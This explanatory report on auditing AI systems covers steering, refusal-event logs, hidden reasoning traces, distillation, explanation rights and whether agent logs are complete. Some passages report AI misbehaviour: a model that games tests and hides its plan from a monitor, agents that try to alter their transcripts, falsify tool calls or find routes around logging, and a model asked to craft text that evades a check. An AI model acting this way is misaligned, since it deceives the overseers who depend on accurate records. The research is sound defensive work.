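1. For principle k, collect the model's activations for responses that broke the principle and for safer responses to the same prompts. Average each group to get two reference points, μ_unsafe and μ_safe.
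2. Compute the direction from the unsafe point to the safe one, scaled to length 1: v_k = (μ_safe − μ_unsafe) / ‖μ_safe − μ_unsafe‖.
3. For a new prompt with activations h, compare the distances to the two points: g_k = ‖h − μ_safe‖ − ‖h − μ_unsafe‖. A positive g_k means that the activations are closer to the unsafe point.
4. Add the directions for every principle with a positive g_k, multiplied by a strength α: h_new = h + α Σ v_k.

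This happens once, after the model processes the prompt and before it generates any output. Adding v_k pushes the activations towards the safe point, which suppresses the opposite direction.

Suppose the shop ran such a model itself. The prompt for the boots question includes the review, so the model's activations might lie 10.4 units from the safe point for the discrimination principle and 9.9 units from the unsafe point. The difference, g_k, is 0.5, and the software would apply the direction for that principle. The log could then record the principle, the value 0.5, the strength and the version of the reference points without including any text.

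The log would need a new record for every response, because the active directions change with the prompt. Steering also works better when the directions are selected for each prompt. In a test of 20 prompts on the smallest model, steering with selected directions cut the number of unsafe results from 12 to 3, while applying all 20 directions to every prompt cut it only to 11.

On 2,000 prompts that Li and colleagues held back for testing, steering reduced unsafe traces by 29 to 77 per cent and unsafe answers by 17 to 44 per cent across three open models. The model with the best balance of safety and ability kept 97.7 per cent of its accuracy on general tests.

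The results for one model, MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, show that reading traces can miss unsafe answers. Steering cut its unsafe traces from 237 to 54 but its unsafe answers only from 212 to 161, so after steering at least 107 prompts must have produced an unsafe answer after a trace that scored below the threshold. An investigator who read only those traces would find them reassuring. A record of the suppressed directions would show her that the software had altered the model's state before the reasoning began, so it would be worth having even alongside the raw trace.

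Only someone with access to the model's internals can produce this record, so most customers of hosted models cannot. The numbers are also hard to interpret without the exact settings. Li and colleagues describe h in one place as an average over the first eight tokens of the prompt and in another as an average over the last eight, which would generally give different values of g_k.

### Refusal events

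A filter verdict records what a safeguard did to one text, but an outsider may want to know whether every request ended in a reply, a refusal or a failure. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes a standard format for recording these outcomes. It is an individual IETF draft that no working group has adopted, and it creates no obligations. The August 2026 version expires on 3 February 2027.

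Kamimura's motivating case is from January 2026. By his account, the AI system Grok generated millions of harmful images that month while its provider claimed moderation was working. Outsiders had no way to check whether the system had refused anything.

Under the draft, the system records an ATTEMPT as soon as it receives a request, before any safety check. This order is meant to stop an operator from logging only the requests that pass. Each ATTEMPT must then have exactly one outcome: DENY for a refusal, GENERATE for a successful response or ERROR for a technical failure. The system signs the records and can register them with an outside log, which returns a receipt. The totals should satisfy:

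number of ATTEMPTs = number of DENYs + number of GENERATEs + number of ERRORs

Besides comparing totals, an auditor must pair the records by their identifiers, because the totals still match if one attempt has two outcomes and another has none. An attempt without an outcome may be a gap in the log or a request still in progress. Kamimura acknowledges that the format cannot reveal a request the system never logged.

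The draft also bars records from containing the prompt. They contain a hash of it instead, and any written reason for a refusal should avoid quoting the prompt. Kamimura wants to keep the audit log from becoming a collection of harmful content. But a hash gives limited privacy for short, common questions, because anyone who suspects that the customer asked "Do these boots run small?" can hash that sentence and compare the result with the hash in the record. Kamimura suggests limiting who can query the records, how often they can do it and how long the operator keeps them.

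For the boots question, the format would produce an ATTEMPT at 14:02:07 and, most naturally, a DENY a few seconds later. The model did generate a draft, but the customer received a refusal, and the format allows only one outcome. The DENY could carry a score and a risk category, such as HATE_CONTENT from Kamimura's sample list. A reader of the two records would conclude that a customer made a request and the system refused it as hate content. The shop's original two-line log gave the same false impression, but the new records would also have a signature and a receipt. The format allows extra fields, so the shop could correct the impression by adding the toxicity source.

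### The filter entry, completed

The filter entry from the boots exchange already has its time, versions and approval. To complete it, the harness must identify the source of the slur. It can do this by running the same filter separately on each text the model received. Suppose the threshold is 0.8, and the customer's message scores 0.01, the system prompt scores 0.02 and review 552 scores 0.96. The harness then confirms that the slur in the draft also appears in the stored copy of the review.

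| Field | Value | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Text checked | Entry 3, the model's draft | Filter |
| Category | Hate | Filter |
| Score and threshold | 0.93 and 0.8 | Filter |
| Action | Block | Filter |
| Score of the customer's message | 0.01 | Filter, at the harness's request |
| Toxicity source | Retrieved document | Harness |
| Source record | Review 552, from entry 2 | Harness |
| Filtered direction | Draft reply; hate; copy in entry 3 | Filter |
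| Suppressed activation direction | Not available | Harness |

The last value is "not available" because the shop uses a hosted model whose provider does not report such interventions. Entering "none" would wrongly imply that the shop knew no interventions had occurred.

The shop can now answer the customer with three of these values. Her message scored 0.01, the filter blocked the model's draft, and the harmful text came from a retrieved document. She doesn't have to read the slur, and the shop doesn't have to reveal the review, the system prompt or any reasoning. With the earlier entries, an investigator could have reached the same conclusion only by opening the draft and the review. The new fields make that unnecessary, and they let the shop find every similar case with one search.

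To find out why the harness chose a refusal about abusive messages, an engineer would look in the harness's code. The fields do not explain the choice, and the model's reasoning wouldn't either, because the model had finished before the filter ran.

The structured fields also don't show why the model copied the slur. The raw trace might settle that, if the shop could get it. If it can't, and the system prompt asks for exact quotations, the shop could test whether that instruction was the cause by running the same review through the model a hundred times with the instruction and a hundred times without it. The 4 August release would still have to be available.

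## The cases for withholding raw reasoning from users and for showing it

The shop answered its customer with three structured fields and no reasoning. It had little choice, because the provider of its hosted model doesn't release the raw reasoning trace. Providers that withhold traces argue that competitors could train on them, that they may contain harmful or private material, and that showing them would create pressure to train models to produce traces that look acceptable. Developers who cannot find faults without the trace want it shown, as do people who want grounds to contest a decision.

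### What the providers show

OpenAI and Anthropic offer summaries on request in place of the raw text, though the developer's organisation may first have to be verified for OpenAI's latest models. Several of Anthropic's recent models may refuse a request to write out their reasoning in the answer, and the response then gives the refusal category as "reasoning_extraction". If part of the reasoning triggers a safety redaction, the customer gets an encrypted block with no readable text, even with summaries switched on.

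Anthropic is also testing a setting that hides the reasoning but shows short progress updates between tool calls. The model writes these updates for the person watching the agent, so they describe what it found and what it will do next. The customer sees a summary of each update, not the model's original text.

Google follows the same pattern. According to its *Gemini thinking*, which covers the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series, the default response contains only the final output, and developers can switch on "thought summaries". Google Cloud turns the summaries on by default in Agent Studio, its tool for building agents. Its documentation calls the displayed text the "full thinking process" in one place and a summary in another. The sample summary, for a simple quadratic equation, includes the sentence "My gut tells me to try factoring", so an investigator could easily mistake it for the raw trace.

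DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights, is an exception. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* describes a field that returns the model's chain of thought as ordinary text next to the answer. Thinking is on by default, and the customer's software must send the text back after a tool call so that the model can continue. A shop that used this service could save the reasoning in its audit trail without asking for permission.

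| Provider | Readable by default | Readable on request | Encrypted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nothing | Summary | Yes, when OpenAI does not store the response |
| Anthropic, recent models | Nothing | Summary | Yes |
| Google | Nothing through the programming interface; summary in Agent Studio | Summary | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Reasoning text | Reasoning text | None mentioned |

### Earlier policies

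OpenAI hid its models' reasoning from users from the start, beginning with o1-preview in September 2024. *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* (Willison, 2024) lists "hidden reasoning tokens" among the main changes for developers. In its announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI gave user experience, competitive advantage and the ability to monitor the model as its reasons, and admitted that the decision had disadvantages. For the later models o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says that users see only summaries of the reasoning, "for safety".

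Anthropic was more open at first. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models, released that May, returned a summary. Anthropic's *extended thinking* gives the reason as "preventing misuse". From Claude Opus 4.7 onwards, Anthropic's models return no readable reasoning by default. Google also replaced raw reasoning with summaries in its developer tools in 2025.

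### Competitors could train on the traces

Distillation means training one model on the output of another. Companies routinely distill their own models, but a competitor can also use distillation to copy a model without permission. Reasoning traces are especially useful for this because, as OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains, they can contain steps that the final answer leaves out.

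OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt, begun in July 2026, to extract this reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports 16,000 extraction requests from more than 4,000 users, concentrated on two days. OpenAI said that people associated with Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, were at the core of the campaign, but didn't say how many requests succeeded. That month, Moonshot had denied that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation.

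The providers give safety as well as commercial reasons for this. A student model may acquire a teacher model's skill at finding software vulnerabilities without the safeguards that stop the teacher from helping an attacker. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) makes the same argument and claims, on early evidence, that new methods have cut data harvesting by 90 to 99 per cent.

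OpenAI tested how much a teacher model's exact reasoning traces add when training student models. Every student started from the same model. Some were given what users normally see, which is the answers, reasoning summaries and tool interactions, while others were also given the exact traces. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that the students with exact traces did better after training on coding and defensive security work. The study supports withholding the traces, though OpenAI has a commercial interest in the result. It compares distillation with and without the exact traces, so hiding them may slow a competitor down but will not stop it from learning from the answers.

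The protections can also hinder investigators. On GPT-6.2 and later models, OpenAI's service discards reasoning if the customer edits anything that came before it. Suppose the shop's engineer replaces the slur in a saved conversation's search result with a harmless word and asks the model to continue. The service would drop any reasoning that followed the edited result, so the engineer would be testing a model that had lost part of its earlier work. Anthropic's recent models run a similar check and may reject the whole request.

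Encryption has also been less reliable than customers might assume. In August 2026, researchers reported that they could recover providers' encrypted reasoning, although according to Tom's Hardware they could not repeat this after the providers acknowledged their report. Customers who store the encrypted blocks should therefore restrict access to them as they would for readable text.

Competition is a strong reason not to give every customer every trace, but a much weaker reason not to show one trace to one person in a dispute, because a competitor would need many traces to train a model. A provider could release the trace behind a disputed loan decision without giving away anything a competitor could use.

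### Traces may contain harmful or private material

OpenAI's advice for gpt-oss, its open-weight model, shows that there are motives besides commercial secrecy for withholding raw reasoning. Competitors can already read that model's reasoning, but OpenAI still tells developers not to show the raw trace to end users, because it may contain harmful content or reveal the developer's instructions, and recommends a filtered summary. The study by Li and colleagues supports this advice, since it found severe content in some traces that ended in harmless answers.

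Researchers have studied private data in traces mostly in personal assistants, which need access to a user's details to be useful. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models invented user profiles and asked whether particular details were appropriate to share in a given situation. A medical condition, for example, is appropriate to share for a doctor's appointment but usually not for a hotel booking. They also tested agents on simulated websites. The traces frequently contained private details, which could slip into the answer by accident or be extracted by an attacker who planted instructions in the agent's input. Making the models reason for longer made their answers more cautious, but their traces leaked more private details.

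Two later studies tried to reduce the leakage. Batra and colleagues (2025), in *SALT*, adjusted a model's activations as it reasoned, a method similar to suppressing an activation direction. On a version of the same test, this cut leakage by about 18 per cent on two models and 31 per cent on a third, so most of it remained. Puerto and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Reasoning Models Are Private Thinkers*, trained six small models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to follow instructions in their reasoning as well as in their answers. Scores on privacy tests rose by up to 51.9 percentage points, though performance on the task itself sometimes fell.

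These results don't show that a user should never see a trace. If an assistant's reasoning repeats a woman's own medical history, she loses no privacy by reading it. The danger is that someone else will, such as a hotel that receives the agent's messages or an employee who opens the log. The shop's case is harder because its trace could name reviewers and would need redacting first. The work of redacting traces for every conversation is a better argument for withholding them than the idea that they are too private to show anyone.

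### Display could make traces less useful for monitoring

Developers use reasoning traces to catch misbehaviour before it causes harm. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), most of them at OpenAI, studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second model, acting as a monitor, caught 60 per cent of the cheating when it read only the first model's actions and 95 per cent when it also read the reasoning.

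The researchers then penalised a model during training whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. The model cheated less at first. With more training it went back to cheating but no longer mentioned the plan in its reasoning, so the monitor no longer detected it. Baker and colleagues advise developers not to train the trace this way. If the trace is unsuitable for users, they suggest that a separate model rewrite it for display and leave the original unchanged.

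The best reason for giving users a summary is that showing them raw reasoning puts pressure on the company to change it. Users will complain when the reasoning is rude or considers something illegal before rejecting it. The easy response is to train the model to write more acceptable reasoning, but the company may then be less able to detect worse behaviour by reading it. OpenAI made the same argument in its 2024 announcement. It said that it could not train the reasoning to follow its policies or please users if the reasoning was to remain useful for monitoring, and that it did not want to show users reasoning that had not been trained in this way.

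Still, the experiment trained a model against a monitor and didn't test what happens when a company shows its traces to the public. A company can tolerate complaints about its traces instead of training them in response, as Anthropic did for a while. When it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it explained in *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) that the visible reasoning sounded more detached than the answers because it had not been given the usual character training. A provider could also train traces that it withholds, and customers who see only summaries would have little chance of noticing.

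Privacy research makes this dilemma harder. Puerto and colleagues made traces safer to show by training models to control what they write in them. The skill of leaving out a customer's address may be hard to separate from the skill of hiding a plan to cheat. A business that wants to protect private data without teaching the model to conceal its reasoning would do better to redact a copy of the trace after the model has finished.

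### What developers lose

Willison objected to hidden reasoning on the day OpenAI introduced it. As a developer, he wanted to know how a model had interpreted his prompt, and he considered hiding those details a big step backwards. The engineer who wants to know why the shop's model copied a slur has the same complaint. She can change the system prompt and rerun the test, but she has to guess which line to change.

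The problem is worse for agents, which may work for hours before producing a result. O'Shei accepts that the reasoning isn't always reliable but says it often contains the first sign that an agent is going wrong. An operator who can read it may be able to stop the agent before it deletes something. This is an argument for live access, which an archive kept for investigators would not provide. Progress updates from Anthropic's models partly meet this need, but the model decides whether to write them and tends to write fewer during long chains of tool calls.

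Some developers discover that the model's reasoning is missing from their logs only when they look for it. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna opened the session logs that Anthropic's programming agent had saved on his computer. He found a signature of about 600 characters and no text where he expected the reasoning. The shop could make the same mistake if it assumed that its saved "thinking" blocks contained reasoning and never checked them.

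Customers also pay for reasoning they cannot read, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google charge for all reasoning tokens, whether or not they return them. OpenAI warns that a model may reach its token limit while still reasoning, in which case the customer pays for a response with no visible output. Providers report the number of hidden tokens, but customers cannot check that number against the text. A contract could let customers inspect the reasoning they paid for while forbidding them to republish it or train on it.

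### The provider writes the summary

A summary is a reasonable compromise for a developer who wants a rough idea of what the model did. Google recommends reading summaries to understand failures and improve prompts, and Gruber and Hilgert found Gemini's summaries useful as evidence. A summary is harder to rely on for settling a dispute, because the provider chooses the model that writes it and can change how that model works.

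In an example from OpenAI's documentation, a model is asked "What is the capital of France?" and answers in one short sentence. In the reasoning summary, the model considers mentioning the city's history, art and culture to add "a hint of that charm", then decides to keep the answer brief. A reader can't tell whether the model considered this or the summariser added it. This doesn't matter for the Paris question, but in the boots case a summary might say that the model "noted offensive language in the review", and the shop would want to know whether the model noticed the slur before or after copying it.

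The summary may not arrive. In the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, one developer who had requested summaries reported an o3 response from August 2025 with 12 empty ones. Another developer, in *Missing Gemini thought summaries*, found that requests had stopped returning the summaries they used to return. These are individual complaints, and the faults may since have been fixed. Google also says a simple request may produce no summary. An operator who relies on summaries should therefore record when one is missing, so an investigator doesn't mistake the gap for a deletion.

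The provider is not neutral either if the model itself is at fault. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could publish only 30 excerpts, but they had read the originals. An ordinary customer has only the summary, and neither she nor the shop can check it.

### What the law gives the person affected

European law gives some people a right to an explanation of an automated decision, but not a general right to the model's reasoning.

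Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that a system makes without meaningful human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. That person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and expected consequences of the processing. The request goes to the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data. In most cases that would be the organisation using the model, such as a lender or employer, not the company that built it.

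Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure systems, even if a person was also involved in the decision. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. The main duties for Annex III systems don't begin until December 2027, so it is doubtful how much anyone can get from Article 86 before then.

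Neither provision would help the customer with the boots, because a shop's refusal to answer a question about sizing has no legal or similarly significant effect on her. She could still ask the shop for the personal data it holds about her. If a stored trace described her as abusive, that remark would probably count as her personal data, since the EU Court of Justice held in *Nowak* (2017) that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data. She would probably be entitled to the passage about her but not to the whole trace.

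### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The Court of Justice explained the requirements of Article 15(1)(h) in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment found that she could not afford it. Dun & Bradstreet, which had carried out the assessment, resisted explaining it, arguing that its method was a trade secret.

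The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data to reach the result, not just a general description of how credit scoring works. The explanation also had to be concise and intelligible, and the Court said neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. It suggested the company might instead tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

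The Court ruled that the company had to give the disputed trade secrets to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the interests on both sides and decide how much the woman requesting it could see. The company could not refuse simply by claiming secrecy, and national law could not exclude access as a general rule whenever a business secret was at stake. Providers can therefore invoke trade secrecy to keep raw reasoning from the public, but the argument doesn't by itself justify keeping relevant information from a regulator.

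### Why an explanation need not be a trace

The judgment concerned a credit score, but the same test suits a decision by a language model. Suppose a bank's AI system turns down a man's loan application after producing 20,000 tokens of reasoning, which is about 15,000 words or an hour's reading. The trace might contain repeated passages from his bank statements, several methods of estimating his income and four mentions of a missed payment, with no indication of how much it mattered. The Court found this kind of detailed description of many steps insufficient.

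A useful explanation could fit in three sentences. The system scored him 540 and the bank requires 560. It counted a missed payment in March against him. Without that missed payment, he would have scored 575 and received the loan. If a bank error caused the missed payment, he now knows what to dispute and what evidence to send, without having read any of the model's reasoning.

The bank has to work out the third sentence by testing. It can rerun the application without the missed payment, several times because the model's output varies, and compare the scores. It needs the original inputs and the version of the system in use at the time of the decision. The trace may help the bank choose which change to test, but the bank cannot tell from the trace alone what would have happened with different data.

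The raw trace could still matter if the man disputes the bank's explanation. Suppose he suspects that his nationality counted against him. If the trace contains reasoning about his nationality, the bank's short explanation might leave it out, and a regulator would want to read the original. But if the bank uses a hosted model, it may have only a summary and a block of ciphertext to hand over. The GDPR request is addressed to the bank, which can't produce text its provider never gave it. Before using such a model for loans, the bank should arrange for the provider to keep the trace and release it to a regulator or court on request.

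## Whether an unaltered log is also complete

A regulator who obtains the bank's records and the provider's trace can check the hash chain against an outside checkpoint to confirm that nobody has changed an entry (integrity). The same check can't confirm that the bank's software recorded everything (completeness). An event that was never recorded can't cause a mismatch, because the hashes cover only existing entries.

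Suppose the shop's harness never writes an entry for the draft in the boots exchange. It chains the other four entries, and the witness stores a checkpoint that covers them. Every later check will pass. Sequence numbers won't reveal the gap, because the harness numbers only the entries it writes. An auditor might notice that the filter's verdict refers to a draft that isn't in the log. But if the harness had left out both the draft and the verdict, the log would look as if the model had refused to answer.

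Zhao and colleagues explain that financial auditing standards distinguish occurrence, meaning that the recorded events happened, from completeness, meaning that every event was recorded. To test completeness, an auditor starts with evidence from outside the books, such as a confirmation from a third party, and looks for the matching entry. An agent's log usually has no outside record to check it against.

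### What harnesses leave out

Some writers on agent logs more or less assume that the logs are complete. *Agentic process evidence* (2026), which specifies fields for logs of agent sessions, says that a modern harness "records the run in full", including the prompts, chain of thought, replies, and the arguments and results of tool calls.

Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used research harness for programming tasks, does not record every tool call a model sends. SWE-agent accepts one call per turn. If a model sends several at once, it rejects them all and prompts the model to send one, but the saved record omits both the rejected calls and the rejection. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the saved records, and the gaps affected 19 runs.

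SWE-agent had refused at least 35 of those 37 calls, so the records omitted attempts rather than actions. An investigator may still need to know about the attempts. If a model issued calls to read a file and delete a folder in the same reply, and then issued only the read call, the record would not show the attempted deletion.

Dai and colleagues examined 365 unaltered records from five harnesses and found 33 that would mislead a reader, 31 of them from SWE-agent. The assumption that an unaltered log is complete therefore holds much better for the other four harnesses, at least on short tasks. But SWE-agent's incomplete records look as orderly as its complete ones, and the researchers noticed the gaps only because they had kept a second record.

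Such second records are rare. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen open-source agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework. In all sixteen, only the harness writes the record. Three keep an append-only log, one of them with a checksum that the framework computes over its own entries, and the other thirteen have no append-only log. A language model made these judgements by reading the source code and citing the relevant lines. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and also found no framework that met the standard. People rechecked some of the audit's other findings but not this one. The audit doesn't cover what a business may have added around a framework, such as a mail gateway with its own log.

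### What readers notice

The Hearsay benchmark tests what someone who wasn't present can learn from a harness's record. Five harnesses each ran fourteen programming tasks twice. Eight tasks recreated faults from production incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of software bugs. Dai and colleagues then repeated the tasks with models from two other companies, for 364 runs in all. The readers were three language models and a panel of volunteers. Each reader received the record of a run, along with the output of the failing test before the run and the final changes to the code, neither of which the harness had written.

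The models usually named the fault, with success rates of 74 to 91 per cent. People did so by majority vote for 11 of the 14 tasks. But the record explains only part of the models' success. Claude Sonnet 5 named the fault in 64 per cent of runs with the two outside items alone and in 91 per cent when it also had the record. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figures were 39 and 81 per cent.

The models overstated how often the passages they quoted rested on anything besides the agent's own words. They marked 87 to 96 per cent of their quotations as having such support, but a mechanical check found it for only 41 to 69 per cent. Even that check was lenient, because it accepted tool output that the harness had filed.

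To test whether readers notice tampering, Dai and colleagues copied 115 records and made one change to each copy, either removing something, rewriting something or adding something that had not happened. They refined the changes until Claude Sonnet 5, shown the original and the altered copy side by side, could not pick the altered one significantly more often than chance. In the main test, each reader saw one version at a time.

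| Reader | Omissions noticed | Rewrites noticed | Additions noticed | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39% | 39% | 66% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22% | 46% | 80% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 79% | 93% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 35% | 25% | 46% | 10% |

Gemini's results look best in the other columns, but it also flagged about two in five of the unaltered records (last column). The volunteers were acquaintances of the researchers, and trained auditors might do better.

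### The 28 false records

Dai and colleagues also tested whether a hash chain would expose a harness that falsifies its record while writing it. They modified one harness, aider, to do this and gave it a hash chain over its own record. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a statement that the agent had rerun the tests and all had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because aider had computed it over the false record. Comparing that record with a separate one exposed the falsification in all 28.

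Two of the models were then asked directly whether each record was a faithful account, and neither could tell records with a missing reply from honest ones. Claude Sonnet 5 called 7 of the 14 incomplete records unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro called 8 of the 14 incomplete records and 11 of 14 honest ones unfaithful.

Both models did better with the added statement, which Claude Sonnet 5 caught in all 14 records and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 11. The statement described a test run, but the record contained no test output, which gave a suspicious reader a reason to doubt it. But when the researchers asked only what had happened in the run, Claude Sonnet 5 quoted the false statement as the agent's own report every time.

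### Adding a second writer

A harness has to call the model and act on the computer, whatever it writes in its log, so Dai and colleagues recorded both activities separately from that log. A proxy between the harness and the model copied every request and reply, and a monitor on the computer recorded file changes and the processes that ran. The monitor later also recorded exit codes, the numbers that programs return to show whether they succeeded.

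A program compared this ledger with the harness's record. Text found only in the ledger meant that the harness had omitted something, and text found only in the record meant that the harness had invented or rewritten something.

In the strictest test, the researchers fixed the rules for this comparison before the runs. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations. It reported no invented or rewritten text in 84 unaltered records. It did report omissions in 15 of them, but SWE-agent's tool calls were in fact missing from those records.

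In an earlier test, the comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations, but under the rules written in advance it also wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. Most of these false alarms occurred because the last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so it never passes through the proxy. Adding exemptions for this and a few similar cases reduced the number of false alarms to one.

Dai and colleagues also gave a model the rules and asked it to add false text that would escape the comparison. All 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence from the same record succeeded, because the program checked only whether the model had produced that sentence at some point. The other 65 attempts used newly written text, and all of them failed. The researchers fixed the program with one line of code after the first round of 50 attempts, and the fixed version caught all 50 in the second round.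 It also raised 2 false alarms in 21 unaltered records from one harness.

These are good results for coding tasks of seven minutes or less. An agent that works for days across several companies' systems would be harder to cover, because it would need a second writer at many more points.

### Why two histories can produce the same log

Dai and colleagues show that readers and hash chains missed omissions in practice. Zhao and colleagues prove that no method that reads only the agent's log can do better.

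The example is the invented firm mentioned earlier, which says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. Before anyone can check this claim, the firm has to specify the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the question and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. The rewritten claim covers every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Each email must fall within a grant, a permission that names the recipient and the attachment, and a signed-in person must have approved the grant before the email was sent.

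An audit of the claim has three possible verdicts:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one email covered by the claim broke the policy. If the fault is a missing grant, the log of grants must be complete for the relevant period.
- **Supported:** the records show that the auditor has every email covered by the claim, and each one follows the policy.
- **Undecidable:** neither of these holds, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

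The proof compares two possible histories. In the first, the agent sends emails a and b, both with valid grants. In the second, it also sends email c without a grant and leaves c out of its log. The logs are then identical:

log in history 1 = (a, b) = log in history 2

An auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases. Only "undecidable" avoids an error in both, because "supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first.

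Signatures and hashes don't distinguish the two histories, because identical entries give identical hashes. An outside witness that stores only checkpoints of the agent's log doesn't either, since the checkpoints would also be the same. The auditor needs a record that would differ between the histories, such as the log of a mail gateway that all outgoing email passes through.

If the audited party alone writes the log, a violation could be missing from it no matter how many honest entries it contains. The auditor therefore cannot report that the claim is supported, because that would require evidence about every email. She may still find evidence against the claim, since a single unapproved email is enough to contradict it.

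### Three emails in the log and four at the gateway

In one part of the firm's invented case, the agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and both checks pass. The log contains three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway, which a different team runs, shows four from the agent's account. The authorization server has no grant matching the fourth email.

It would be easy to conclude that the agent sent an unapproved email and hid it. Zhao and colleagues give three explanations that fit the records:

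1. The agent sent the email by a route that its log doesn't cover.
2. The agent sent it normally, but the log lost the entry.
3. A person sent it from the same account.

The verdict on the fourth email is therefore "undecidable". To settle it, the auditor needs another record, such as a gateway log showing which program sent each message. If the agent sent the email and the log of grants is complete for the period, the email contradicts the firm's claim. If a person sent it, the claim doesn't cover it, and the agent's log may be complete.

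The second record is still useful, because without the gateway an auditor would have seen three emails and a valid signature, and would have had no reason to look for a fourth email.

### How independent the second writer must be

The agent should not control either record. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents log to a simple file that a malicious tool can overwrite, and recommends restricting write access and using append-only or tamper-evident storage. Agents may also try to tamper with the records themselves. METR (2026) reported that the agents in the July 2026 attack looked for ways to alter their own transcripts. Removing the agent's write access protects the entries already in the log, but the agent may still act in ways that the log doesn't cover.

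Zhao and colleagues assume that the second writer is outside the audited party's control and accurately records whatever passes through it. In their example, the audited party is the agent and the team that runs it, and other teams at the same firm run the gateway and the authorization server. That separation may satisfy the firm's own auditors, but a client who suspects the whole firm would have less reason to accept it, because one manager could instruct all three teams.

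The ledger in Hearsay has the same weakness. Dai and colleagues assume that the operator, who runs the computer and the proxy, is honest. An operator who rewrote both the record and the ledger could make them agree. To address this, the researchers compare the ledger with the copy kept by the model's provider. They retrieved the provider's copies of 708 model calls, and every one matched the ledger exactly. In later runs with two other harnesses, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls, though these also matched. For a customer in dispute with a shop, the provider's copy is better evidence than a record from the shop's own proxy, provided she or an auditor can get it directly from the provider.

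A second writer can also accurately record false information. Dai and colleagues modified a harness so that it replaced the output of a failed test with a pass before either the model or the log received it. The proxy recorded the false result because the harness had sent it to the model. The exit codes revealed the change in all 11 runs where it took place and produced no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs. A log of the messages between the agent and the model therefore also needs a separate record of what happened on the computer.

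Zhao and colleagues also assume that the audited party may leave out actions but never invents them. This is doubtful, since harnesses in the Hearsay tests added false entries and agents in the July incident falsified tool calls. Without the assumption, the agent's log still can't prove completeness, because even more histories could have produced the same log. Some findings against the agent also become weaker. If the only evidence that the agent sent an email is its own log, the auditor must consider that the entry may be false.

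The hardest condition to meet is that no action can bypass the second writer. Dai and colleagues enforced it in 84 runs by blocking all of the harness's network connections except the one to the proxy, and no outside connection succeeded. A working business can rarely isolate an agent so completely. If the firm's agent has a web browser, it could bypass the gateway by sending an attachment through a webmail site. The log and the gateway might then agree on three emails while both omit this one. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents found an unplanned route of this kind in the shared package store.

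### Cost and private data

A second record takes little extra computing, but an operator may object that it costs money and creates another store of private data. In the Hearsay tests, the proxy added about a millisecond to each model call. The ledger needed at least 1.08 times as much storage as the records it checked, and 2.78 times as much in the form the researchers used, because some harnesses rewrite their whole record at every step.

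Labour is likely to cost more. Each record format needs its own comparison rules, and the 37 false alarms show what can happen when the comparison includes records that the rule writers hadn't seen. Someone has to update the rules as the harness changes and investigate the discrepancies the comparison reports. Keeping the ledger independent also means paying another team or company to run it.

The privacy objection is stronger. A proxy that copies all traffic to and from the model collects every customer's messages and every document the harness retrieves. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* recommends selective logging with controlled access for this reason, and Zhao and colleagues would limit the second record to the fields needed to decide the claim and keep them for a limited time. For the email policy, the gateway needs to record the recipient, the time, the sending program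 and the attachment's hash, but not the text of the email.

This restraint limits what the second record can prove. A gateway that stores four fields can reveal a missing email but not a false sentence in the agent's account of its work. Dai and colleagues could detect false sentences only because they had kept the text. The operator has to decide which claims matter enough to justify the extra data. A full copy of the traffic is probably unnecessary for a shop assistant that answers questions about sizing. An agent that can move money or send confidential files probably needs an independent record of those actions, which the bank or mail gateway may already keep.

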